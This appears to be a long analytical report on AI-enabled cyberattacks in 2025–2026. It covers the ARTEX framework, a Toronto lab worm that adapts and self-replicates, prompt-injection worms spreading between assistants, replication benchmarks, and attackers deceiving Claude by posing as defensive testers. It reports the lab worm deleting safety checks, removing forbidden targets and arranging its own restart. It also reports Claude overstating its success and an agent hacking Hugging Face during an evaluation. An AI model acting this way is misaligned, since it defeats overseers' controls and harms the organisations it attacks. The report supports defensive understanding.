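The fourth claim is true as stated, but its importance depends on what attackers can do with openly available models. They may not need the best ones. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) observes that tools like ARTEX change the speed of attacks and the number of organisations they reach, but not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Restricting the strongest models to vetted users might delay the discovery of new kinds of flaw, but it would do less to prevent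 attacks on old, unpatched flaws.

### Cobalt Strike

People who doubt that AI agents create a new problem can point to Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing program from 2012. Testers use it to imitate an intruder already inside a network, so that a company can see whether its security team would notice. Its owner, Fortra, sells it only to vetted buyers, but criminals and state-backed groups used pirated copies, and it became one of the most familiar tools in serious intrusions. Microsoft linked pirated copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

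On 31 March 2023 a US court granted Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, an order against servers behind pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing software. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency notified internet companies of 690 IP addresses that hosted the software illegally, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

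The testing tool became a popular weapon without AI, and vetting customers did not prevent this. The case also shows that abuse can be reduced, but doing so took a company with a legal right to protect and several years of work by lawyers and police, which began long after the abuse did.

AI agents can make more of the operator's decisions than older tools could. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) contrasts traditional control software, which relies on pre-scripted components, with newer frameworks that adjust their methods in response to results. This slightly understates what the older tools allowed, since a person using Cobalt Strike could also read the results and try something else. But that person had to be skilled and could attend to only so many networks at a time.

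According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. If that is right, agents mainly relieve the shortage of skilled labour that used to limit how much harm a tool like Cobalt Strike could do. This fits CISA's observation that the techniques and flaws are the same. Patching a flaw protects a company equally against agents and people who try to exploit it, but the company may have less time to install the patch.

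This is still some way short of autonomous adaptive malware. The Hacker News reports that in the campaigns researchers had documented by early December, people chose the targets and oversaw the runs.

### What happened when the developer withdrew ARTEX

The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October 2026. In an accompanying statement, quoted by Cox (2026) in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, the developer called malicious use of the tool "entirely counter to my original intent" and announced that the project would become closed-source, with no more updates. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, the developer also denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. Greig dates the release to August, not July, which would make the time between release and abuse even shorter.

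An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, nearly 18,500 users had starred (bookmarked) it. The FBI estimates that the original collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks. Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing copies in late November.

The figures that news reports most often repeat on the spread of ARTEX come from Intezer, a security company. Intezer searched data that another company, Validin, had gathered by crawling the internet between 1 June and 24 November. It looked for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people run the tool, and counted those that anybody on the public internet could reach. The Hacker News published the results on 4 December:

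| Exposed ARTEX consoles, 1 June to 24 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All consoles seen | 8,427 |
| First seen after the withdrawal | 7,596 |
| Online in the final week | About 4,200 |
| Reachable for 30 days or more | 1,458 |

About 90% of the consoles first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. Fewer than ten new ones appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. The Hacker News presents this as the opposite of the withdrawal's intended effect.

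The withdrawal seems to have come too late to stop ARTEX from spreading, but the figures do not show that it caused the growth. The table implies that 831 consoles had appeared by 8 October. At August's rate, only a few dozen of them could date from that month, so most of them probably appeared in September and the first week of October. ARTEX was therefore spreading quickly while the original was still available. The English translation and publicity about the attacks could both have sped up the spread afterwards. Nobody knows how many consoles there would have been without the withdrawal.

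Intezer counted internet addresses, not separate users, so a console that moved to a new server appears twice. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, which means far fewer than 8,427 were running at any one time. But the count leaves out every console behind a firewall or on a private network, where a careful attacker would have good reason to put one.

Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported on 5 November that Censys, a company that maps the internet, had separately detected 1,465 machines running exposed copies. Intezer's total is much higher, but it adds up almost six months of sightings and its data run nearly three weeks longer. The two counts are compatible because so many consoles were short-lived. The FBI's figure of over 1,600 for early November is probably not an independent count, since Greig's report links the research behind the FBI's alert to Censys.

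It is much harder to tell how many of the consoles belonged to attackers. Researchers run ARTEX to study it, and red teams use it to simulate attacks with the owner's permission. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that people were using at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies alongside other malicious tools. This suggests that some users were attackers, but red teams use such tools too, and an attacker might run ARTEX on a server with nothing else on it. The share of copies run by attackers could therefore be higher or lower than a tenth.

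The police operation against Cobalt Strike would also be difficult to repeat, because most consoles are short-lived and a list of their addresses would soon be out of date. ARTEX also has no owner like Fortra, with a commercial licence and years to enforce it. Its developer has stopped distributing the original and has no control over the copies, whether or not all 7,596 later consoles belong to honest testers.

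## Has adaptive self-spreading malware been shown to work in the laboratory?

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, reported a laboratory worm that spread through most of a small test network without human direction. It worked out how to attack each machine it reached, then installed a copy of itself there that attacked others. ARTEX, by contrast, does not copy itself, and people still choose its targets.

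Autonomous, adaptive and self-replicating malware therefore works in the laboratory, at least against vulnerable, undefended machines. How well it would work on real networks depends mostly on what the researchers left out of their test network and on one ability of the worm that they tested separately.

### The experiment

Earlier research had shown that AI agents could carry out penetration tests and that language models could copy themselves onto a machine they had been given access to. Guan and colleagues investigated whether one program could combine these abilities and spread across different kinds of machine without advance information about their vulnerabilities. They used an open-weight language model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models), and did not retrain it.

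The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some were published flaws that attackers have used in real intrusions. Others were mistakes, such as default passwords or a badly written web application, that have no ready-made exploit. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, each time releasing the worm from one attacking machine and letting it run for seven days.

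| Stage | Average per run, out of 33 machines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Took over the machine | 23.1 | 44% of exploitation attempts |
| Started a copy there | 20.4 | 88% of machines taken over |

Taking over a machine here means gaining administrator control of it. The malware copied itself through about five generations on average, and seven in the longest chains.

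The worm could change its own code, so the researchers did not rely on its logs. They connected directly to every machine and looked for signs of a takeover and a running copy of the worm. The figures for identifying weaknesses are less reliable, because another language model judged whether the worm's description of a weakness matched the real one.

WannaCry could have infected at most one of the 33 machines, because only one had the flaw it exploited. The AI worm could adapt its attacks, so it took over 23 on average, although it succeeded in only 8 of 30 attempts on the machine with WannaCry's flaw.

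A conventional worm that carried exploits for many published flaws would have done better than WannaCry. The adaptive worm's success against machines with ordinary mistakes is therefore better evidence of adaptation, since no fixed list of exploits would have covered them all. When Guan and colleagues weighted every machine equally, the adaptive worm's exploitation success rate was 55% for these mistakes and 52% for published flaws.

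### Checking the success rates

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70% of the network, not the 73.8% that Guan and colleagues state. Their figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of identified weaknesses that led to a takeover. Their figure for replication, 61.8% of the network, is correct. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, but news reports and later papers may well repeat the higher number.

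The 44% figure probably covers only attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness. The paper's results for individual machines add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or about 34%. That is close to the result expected if the worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts and took over the machine in 44% of those, which would be about 36% overall.

With either figure, most attempts failed. The worm still spread through most of the network because its copies kept attacking, making about 66 attempts per run, or two per machine. It compromised one machine on every attempt and another only once in 54 attempts. In about two thirds of the failures, the worm chose a suitable attack but carried it out incorrectly, for example with a syntax error.

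Better models make these mistakes less often, and open-weight models have improved a lot since 2025. Repeating the experiment with a current model would probably produce a higher success rate on the same machines, but it would not show how well the worm works against machines that are harder to attack.

### Flaws newer than the model

A language model's knowledge ends when its training does, so a worm that relied only on that knowledge would become outdated. To test this, Guan and colleagues gave three of the machines flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training, and gave the worm access to published information about them. The worm took over those machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), well above its success rate across the whole network.

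Two of the three new flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator, a type of attack the worm was good at in general, so the result does not mean that new flaws are easier for the worm than old ones. The published information on both of these flaws included instructions for exploiting them. The result is therefore strong evidence that the worm can use new instructions, but weaker evidence that it could devise an exploit from a short notice that only says a flaw exists.

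Either ability would give defenders less time to install a patch. But human attackers can be fast too. They were exploiting the third flaw, in a programming tool called Marimo, within ten hours of its disclosure. A worm of this kind could also try the new flaw on every machine it can reach, without a person adapting the attack each time.

### Are further infections really almost free?

Guan and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that an AI worm removes the attacker's trade-off between tailoring attacks and spreading them cheaply. Skilled attackers' time is expensive, so they tend to save tailored intrusions for valuable targets. An ordinary worm costs almost nothing extra per victim but cannot tailor its attack. The AI worm tailors its attack to each machine and runs its language model on GPUs it has taken over, so the victims supply the computing power.

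The same design would prevent a provider from stopping the attack by closing an account, because the worm carries its own open-weight model. Each GPU it captures would give it another place to run that model.

The main runs did not fully test either point. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so every copy of the worm used the same shared pool of GPUs. The laboratory therefore supplied the worm's computing power, and switching off the pool would have stopped all the copies from choosing new attacks.

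Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately. They attached real GPUs to the five machines meant to have them and gave the worm administrator logins for those machines. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, the worm got the model running and started a copy of itself that used it. It started an ordinary copy, which relies on a model running elsewhere, in 93.8% of attempts on the same machines.

Each part of the cycle therefore works, and the parts would probably work together. Nobody has yet reported a run in which this worm spread for a week using only the computing power it captured. The pool gave each run about as much capacity as a worm would have after capturing a few GPUs, so a real worm starting from a single machine might spread more slowly.

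The attacker's costs would also depend on how many machines with suitable GPUs the worm finds. About one in seven machines in the test network was meant to have one. Many offices have none, and a worm there would need computing power from somewhere else. The attacker could supply it cheaply. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for one GPU of a type used in the Toronto experiment at $1 to $2 an hour. But the attacker would then be paying for computing power again, and defenders could cut the worm's connection to it.

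### A network with no defenders

Every machine in the experiment had a deliberately planted weakness that the worm could exploit. In a well-run company, most machines might have no such weakness, and the worm would have to search for the exceptions. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The share of the test network that the worm took over therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a real company's network it would reach.

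The network also had no antivirus software, no endpoint detection (software that watches a machine for suspicious behaviour) and no active firewall, and nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it. Every machine could connect to every other, and the researchers supplied working logins for at least two of them at the start.

The worm might have been easy to notice. Its creators deliberately left out features that would help it hide, and it behaved in consistent ways that monitoring tools could recognise. It also took about five days to reach half the network, whereas WannaCry spread worldwide within hours. A competent security team would have had several days to notice dozens of failed attacks.

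*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment alongside other threats, similarly judges the results to be stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It also notes that familiar measures such as patching and isolating machines still block the routes the worm uses to spread.

The headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, is too strong if readers take it to mean that patching is useless. A patch still protects a machine that has no other weakness, but a single patch cannot stop the whole outbreak the way it could with WannaCry.

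Guan and colleagues reply that these limits reflect the maturity of their prototype and don't change the type of threat. They add that a future attacker could also use the model's reasoning to avoid detection. That is plausible, but it is still a prediction. Hiding from a security team that is actively looking is a different task from exploiting a known weakness, and an agent that fails two out of three attempts leaves a lot of evidence.

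### How the researchers isolated the worm

The worm could gain full control of any machine it ran on, so Guan and colleagues placed every important safeguard outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it.

A filter blocked traffic from leaving the test network unless a rule allowed it. When the worm tried to download software, its requests went to a local store of saved files instead of the internet. The team cut the laboratory's own servers off from the outside. The worm could start only with a permit from a service in the laboratory, so nobody could run it on an ordinary laptop by accident. Another program checked these controls continuously, and the permit service did not let new copies start if any control had failed.

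The precautions were necessary, because the worm repeatedly edited its own code when something got in its way. It sometimes removed a machine's address from its list of forbidden targets before attacking that machine. When a faulty safety check prevented new copies from starting, it deleted the check. In two runs, it arranged for a copy to restart if somebody shut it down. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The researchers observed no escape from the laboratory.

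One accident shows how hard such a worm could be to remove. In a run that the researchers excluded from their results, they had mistakenly packaged the worm with a file of administrator passwords for the test network. The worm found the passwords and spread much faster. After 80 hours the team shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again.

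A review after the experiments found a small gap in the worm's isolation. The worm could have sent one-way messages to a few services on its host computer, though not to the internet. It could also have escaped if the virtualisation software had a serious unknown flaw. Guan and colleagues recommend that outside experts review the isolation in future experiments of this kind, separately from the science.

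### Worms that spread as text

People also use "AI worm" to mean a prompt injection message that makes one AI assistant pass it on to the next. The message does not break into a machine through a software flaw, and it does not copy a language model, because each victim already runs one. The best-known early example is Morris II, from 2024, which spread between AI email assistants in a small test environment.

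In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more persistent version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran the real software on private networks with five language models. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and passed through as many as five assistants in a row. Chains tended to die out because the models paraphrased the message as they passed it on, until it no longer worked. An adapted version spread about as well on a second assistant, Hermes Agent.

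OpenClaw already had a sandbox, a setting that restricts what the assistant can do on its computer, which stopped the attack completely. But none of the publicly available configurations that Zhang, Wei and colleagues examined had the controls switched on that could break the cycle of infection.

AgentWorm is a worm in that it replicates, and it needs no operator once started. It does not adapt the way the Toronto worm does, because it depends on a suitable assistant reading its message. It poses no risk to a company that runs no such assistants, but a company that gives them broad permissions could be exposed even if all its ordinary software is patched. The two kinds of worm therefore require separate precautions.

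### Tests of self-replication

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were studying whether models could replicate themselves before anyone connected that ability to a worm. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the component skills of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy of the model on it. The leading models at the time succeeded on many tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication. AISI cautioned that even a model that passed every task might not be able to combine the steps.

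Other researchers soon had models do the copying from start to finish, but on machines the researchers had given them access to. These tests show that a model can install software, but not whether it could get into a machine whose owner wants to keep it out.

In May 2026, a month before the Toronto paper, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added the break-in. They told a model to break into a web server, copy a language model onto it and get the copy running. The table shows results for several of the models they tested, excluding runs in which the model refused.

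| Model that carried out the attack | Released | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only Qwen copied itself. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and could not copy their own parameters, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Some models often refused, including GPT-5.4, which did so in 46 of 82 runs.

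In a further trial, Air and colleagues started Qwen on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. This was only one demonstration, however, and when the group measured a larger Qwen model over successive steps, its success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6%.

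These targets were even easier to attack than the Toronto ones. Each had a single easy flaw, no defences, and a login that real web servers rarely store. The researchers also named the target in advance. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede most of this. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable GPUs that the model can also break into.

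Even so, the Palisade results are the closest thing to independent support for the Toronto experiment. A different group, using different models and software, also got a single-GPU model to break into machines and produce copies that did the same. The jump from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart is also a reason to expect that the Toronto worm's mistakes will not protect defenders for long.

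All these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try on its own. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using self-replicating agents than about a model escaping by itself.

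### Could a worm do without powerful GPUs?

The shortage of suitable GPUs matters less if smaller models become good enough. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined this possibility for Anthropic in October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They considered cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which have little computing power but are extremely common.

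Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could get a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and that working replicators could follow soon afterwards.

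This is a forecast based on partial tests, and no such worm is publicly known. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers called their estimate rough and based it on one type of gadget and one past botnet, Kimwolf, which had hijacked more than two million devices at its peak. They expected such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. It would be hard to eradicate because it would have no central point to switch off, and the owner of an infected TV box might never look for it.

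### Reactions since June

No independent group appears to have repeated the Toronto experiment by early December 2026, so the exact success rates come from one team. The lack of replication is unsurprising, because the worm's code is not public and the university is still arranging access for vetted researchers.

*Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) describes the worm as a confirmation, not a breakthrough, which is about half right. Capable penetration-testing agents and self-copying models already existed, and anyone following the field could have predicted that somebody would combine them. But earlier tests had not shown how far such a program would get through a varied network over several days, or that a small model from 2025 would be enough.

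A more substantial disagreement is about what limits dangerous worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identifies the main bottleneck for worms like WannaCry as "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by a user and give the attacker a high level of control. Very few people can develop them. The Toronto worm did not need to invent any because it used known flaws and common mistakes.

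The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of outbreak. A worm that hits hundreds of thousands of organisations in a day needs an unpatched flaw that they all share. A worm that spreads through a single poorly maintained network can use whatever weaknesses it finds there. The Toronto experiment supports the possibility of the second kind but provides little evidence about the first.

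Most damage estimates concern the first kind. In 2025 GovAI surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters. When they were asked to suppose that AI systems that can help develop elite exploits were widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. They also do not apply to a worm like the Toronto one, which would probably do its damage more slowly and to organisations that had left known weaknesses open.

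## How autonomous are the AI-driven attacks seen so far?

Nobody has publicly reported a worm like the Toronto one outside a laboratory, but attackers have handed AI a growing share of their work since late 2025. In the best-documented cases, AI agents carried out most steps of an intrusion while people picked the targets and made the main decisions. The strongest evidence of autonomy is a system Google described in November 2026, which studied new patches, wrote exploits and launched them with no person involved.

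### Malware that consults a language model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, described the first malware it had seen using language models while running. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports at least five such malware families. Until then, researchers had mostly found hackers using AI to write better phishing messages.

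Ordinary malware carries its code with it, but programs such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL got new code by sending requests to a model, either to perform a task or to disguise the program from security tools. The malware's developers had already decided what to request, so the model determined only how the code was written.

PROMPTFLUX looks the most like autonomous adaptive malware. It used Gemini, Google's model, to rewrite its code, and it tried to copy itself to other drives. The rewriting helped it hide but gave it no new way to attack. Google considered PROMPTFLUX experimental and saw no evidence that it could break into a device or network. Google called this use of AI "still nascent", but also a significant step towards more autonomous and adaptive malware.

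In February 2026 Google reported another malware family, HONESTCUE, that used Gemini experimentally to write code for a later stage of an attack. Google can study such programs directly, so it is more certain of how they work than of who used them or how often. It can also block their access to Gemini, a control that no provider had over the Toronto worm.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

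Later that November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more capable use of AI. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

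The attackers connected Claude Code to common open-source penetration-testing tools and built software that fed it one task after another. Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the networks and collected data. People chose the targets and objectives, and Anthropic estimated that they stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, or to decide what data to take.

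The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and they divided the work into small pieces. Irregular, a company that runs attack simulations with AI developers, explains in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that each request looked like an ordinary security task and the attack was visible only in the sequence of requests.

Claude often overstated its success. It claimed access it did not have and treated public information as an important discovery, so people had to check whether stolen credentials worked and which findings were worth pursuing. Irregular considers the need for this checking one of the main practical barriers to fully autonomous attacks. The barrier is probably lower now, since models have improved a lot in a year and software can do some of the checking, such as testing whether an exploit works.

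Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company could see what the attackers asked for and what Claude did, but it could see less of what they did without Claude. Anthropic did not publish data that would let outsiders check its figure of 80 to 90% for Claude's share of the work. That figure also measures only the amount of work, and a person who does 10% of it can still make all the most important decisions, such as which government to spy on.

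### Faster campaigns in 2026

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described a shift from early AI-enabled operations to AI use on an "industrial scale". Its September edition described an apparently financially motivated attacker who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours.

The human attacker supplied a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. CyberInsider reports that the attacker got into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up the agents there, whereas ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports that the agents also helped with the initial break-in. In either case, the agents did planning and building that would normally take a skilled person much longer. Google still did not consider this fully autonomous. *Google says an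 AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that the September edition reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use.

By then, attackers were also using ARTEX, the penetration-testing tool that its developer later withdrew. CISA calls ARTEX and similar tools agentic offensive frameworks, meaning software in which language-model agents automate stages of an attack.

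The Hacker News describes two ARTEX campaigns by groups that security companies link to China. In the ConnectWise attack, Microsoft found that agents run by a group it calls Storm-0940 tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike reported that another group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in October, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

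Vapor Panda's campaign is one of the few cases where the numbers of targets and serious intrusions are both public. Fewer than 5% of the targets ended up with malware, but nine intrusions is a lot for one campaign. Attackers who can try hundreds of organisations with little effort can accept a low success rate.

Criminals have also used ARTEX. The FBI's November alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

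### Google's case with no human in the loop

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its researchers had found a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models, some of which ran locally.

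Exploit_agent, an AI agent described in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), monitors popular web applications for patches. When a patch appears, it compares the old and new code to infer the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it against systems that may not have installed the patch yet. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws, because a patch gives them a limited amount of code to study.

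The same server held data stolen from victims and scripts for other parts of an intrusion, including one that removed rival attackers' tools. The stolen data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or state as responsible.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage, but the words he quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws. The presence of scripts for later stages does not show that AI ran them unattended. People also had to build the system and connect the models, and they probably chose which applications it monitored.

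It is also unclear how well exploit_agent works. It was labelled a pilot in its settings, and none of these accounts gives the number of sites it broke into. Some of the stolen data could have come from the attackers' other tools. Many AI-written exploits are useless. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

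Even so, the case is strong evidence that at least one group has removed people from a part of the attack that used to need an expert. Other attackers still involve people but work just as quickly. After two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software were disclosed in late August, researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley describes a campaign that began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that language models had helped to write. At one organisation, the intruders gained control of the whole Windows network within minutes of getting in.

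### Unit 42's campaigns and the Swiss attacks

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its own account, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), on 24 November. The team tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous AI agents to automate intrusions across several types of system. The agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. This supports the findings from the ARTEX cases, in which the agent contributed by choosing and combining familiar tools.

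Switzerland confirmed the same week that attackers had used AI agents against targets in the country for the first time. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of five attacks succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers, and two of those three succeeded without causing major disruption.

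The Swiss cyber agency says the agents find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own, and switch methods when defences respond. It has not published which decisions people made in the five cases, who the attackers were or how investigators established that agents were involved. It named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of available tools.

Four of the five attacks succeeded, but AI agents' success rate across all attacks is probably far lower. The agency learned of the cases from victims, some of whom came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report an intrusion than a failed attempt.

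Italy's national incident response team makes a stronger claim about autonomy. According to The Hacker News, the team itself observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours, running in parallel without human input and adjusting their actions within seconds. People could still be directing these campaigns, because an agent can work this way for hours after a person has chosen its targets.

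### The official assessments

CISA's alert of 30 November reported "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert does not separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

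CISA sees a change in the speed and scale of attacks but not in technique, though it adds that attackers now try a greater variety of routes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026), the NCSC believes that the weaknesses are old and that the common security tools the agents use give attackers no new capability.

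There may already be an exception. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese hackers using Cairn, another of these frameworks, while breaking into several Asian universities, and that they allegedly used it to discover a previously unknown flaw. If so, agents are sometimes finding new flaws for attackers to use. CISA's description still fits most of the reported attacks, but it may become outdated as models improve.

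On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described a wider shift towards "largely automated" attacks. It reported campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement. According to the FBI, agents make decisions faster than people, quickly change requests that fail and use credentials they find along the way.

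Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order from the Trump administration directs it to. The new term is only a change of vocabulary, not a claim that attackers have machines far more intelligent than people. CISA's alert also uses it.

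People still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the "largely automated" attacks, according to The Hacker News' report on the notice. Exploit_agent is the hardest case to fit that description because nobody supervised each exploit, but a person could still have decided which websites it should attack.

### Does any case combine autonomy, adaptation and self-replication?

| Case | What people did | Autonomy | Adaptation | Self-replication |
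|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | Wrote the malware and its requests to the model | By design, but experimental | In its disguise, not its attack | Attempted |
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Chose targets, approved main steps, checked results | Partial | Yes | None reported |
| ARTEX campaigns, 2026 | Chose targets and oversaw runs | Partial | Yes | None reported |
| Exploit_agent, 2026 | Built and configured the system | Yes, in finding and exploiting flaws | Writes a new exploit for each flaw | None reported |
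| Swiss attacks, 2026 | Not public | Yes, according to the Swiss agency | Yes, according to the Swiss agency | None reported |

No public case outside a laboratory clearly shows malware that runs on its own, adapts its attack and spreads by copying itself. PROMPTFLUX was designed to run alone and copy itself, but it could not change how it attacked and had no demonstrated ability to break in. The later systems could adapt much better, but they did not spread by copying themselves.

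Anthropic's October research was a forecast by Zhou and Freeman, not a report of a released worm, though some headlines suggest otherwise. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), for example, introduces the research as having identified a new AI-powered threat.

Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. This may have been the most autonomous break-in of the year. It began in a security evaluation, and no attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The incident shows that an agent can attack a real organisation without anybody intending it to, but it was not a case of self-spreading malware.

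Attackers may have little need for self-replication. A group running ARTEX on its own server can attack hundreds of organisations in parallel. Putting a copy on each victim's machine would give investigators a sample to study, and each copy would need a language model to make decisions. Self-replication becomes more useful when defenders are good at finding and shutting down the attackers' servers, or when an attacker wants the malware to keep spreading without central control.

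### How reliable is the public record?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI models. A dramatic report can attract customers, and calling a case "the first" attracts attention. Palo Alto Networks lists 15 of its products and services above the text on the web page for its Unit 42 report. Anthropic and Google sell AI for defenders as well as the models that attackers misuse.

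These companies' interest is a better reason to doubt their descriptions of how new or autonomous an attack was than to doubt that it happened. Google's November claim is more credible because two months earlier the company had reported seeing no fully autonomous pipelines. Anthropic's disclosure is also more credible because it was embarrassing to admit that attackers had used its own model for most of their work.

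Government agencies do not have the same commercial interest, and CISA, the Italian team and the NCSC all say they have seen attacks themselves. But their accounts are not fully independent. CISA's alert refers readers to reports by Google and Microsoft. Microsoft, the FBI and Canadian officials all report that attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, and some of these accounts may describe the same intrusions.

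The known attacks probably include too many noisy and careless ones and too few quiet ones, and nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. Today's frameworks are noisy, so attacks that use them are easier to find. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operators left a server exposed. More careful attackers could run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no AI company can see their requests. Irregular adds that they could divide an attack among several providers, so that none sees enough to recognise it.

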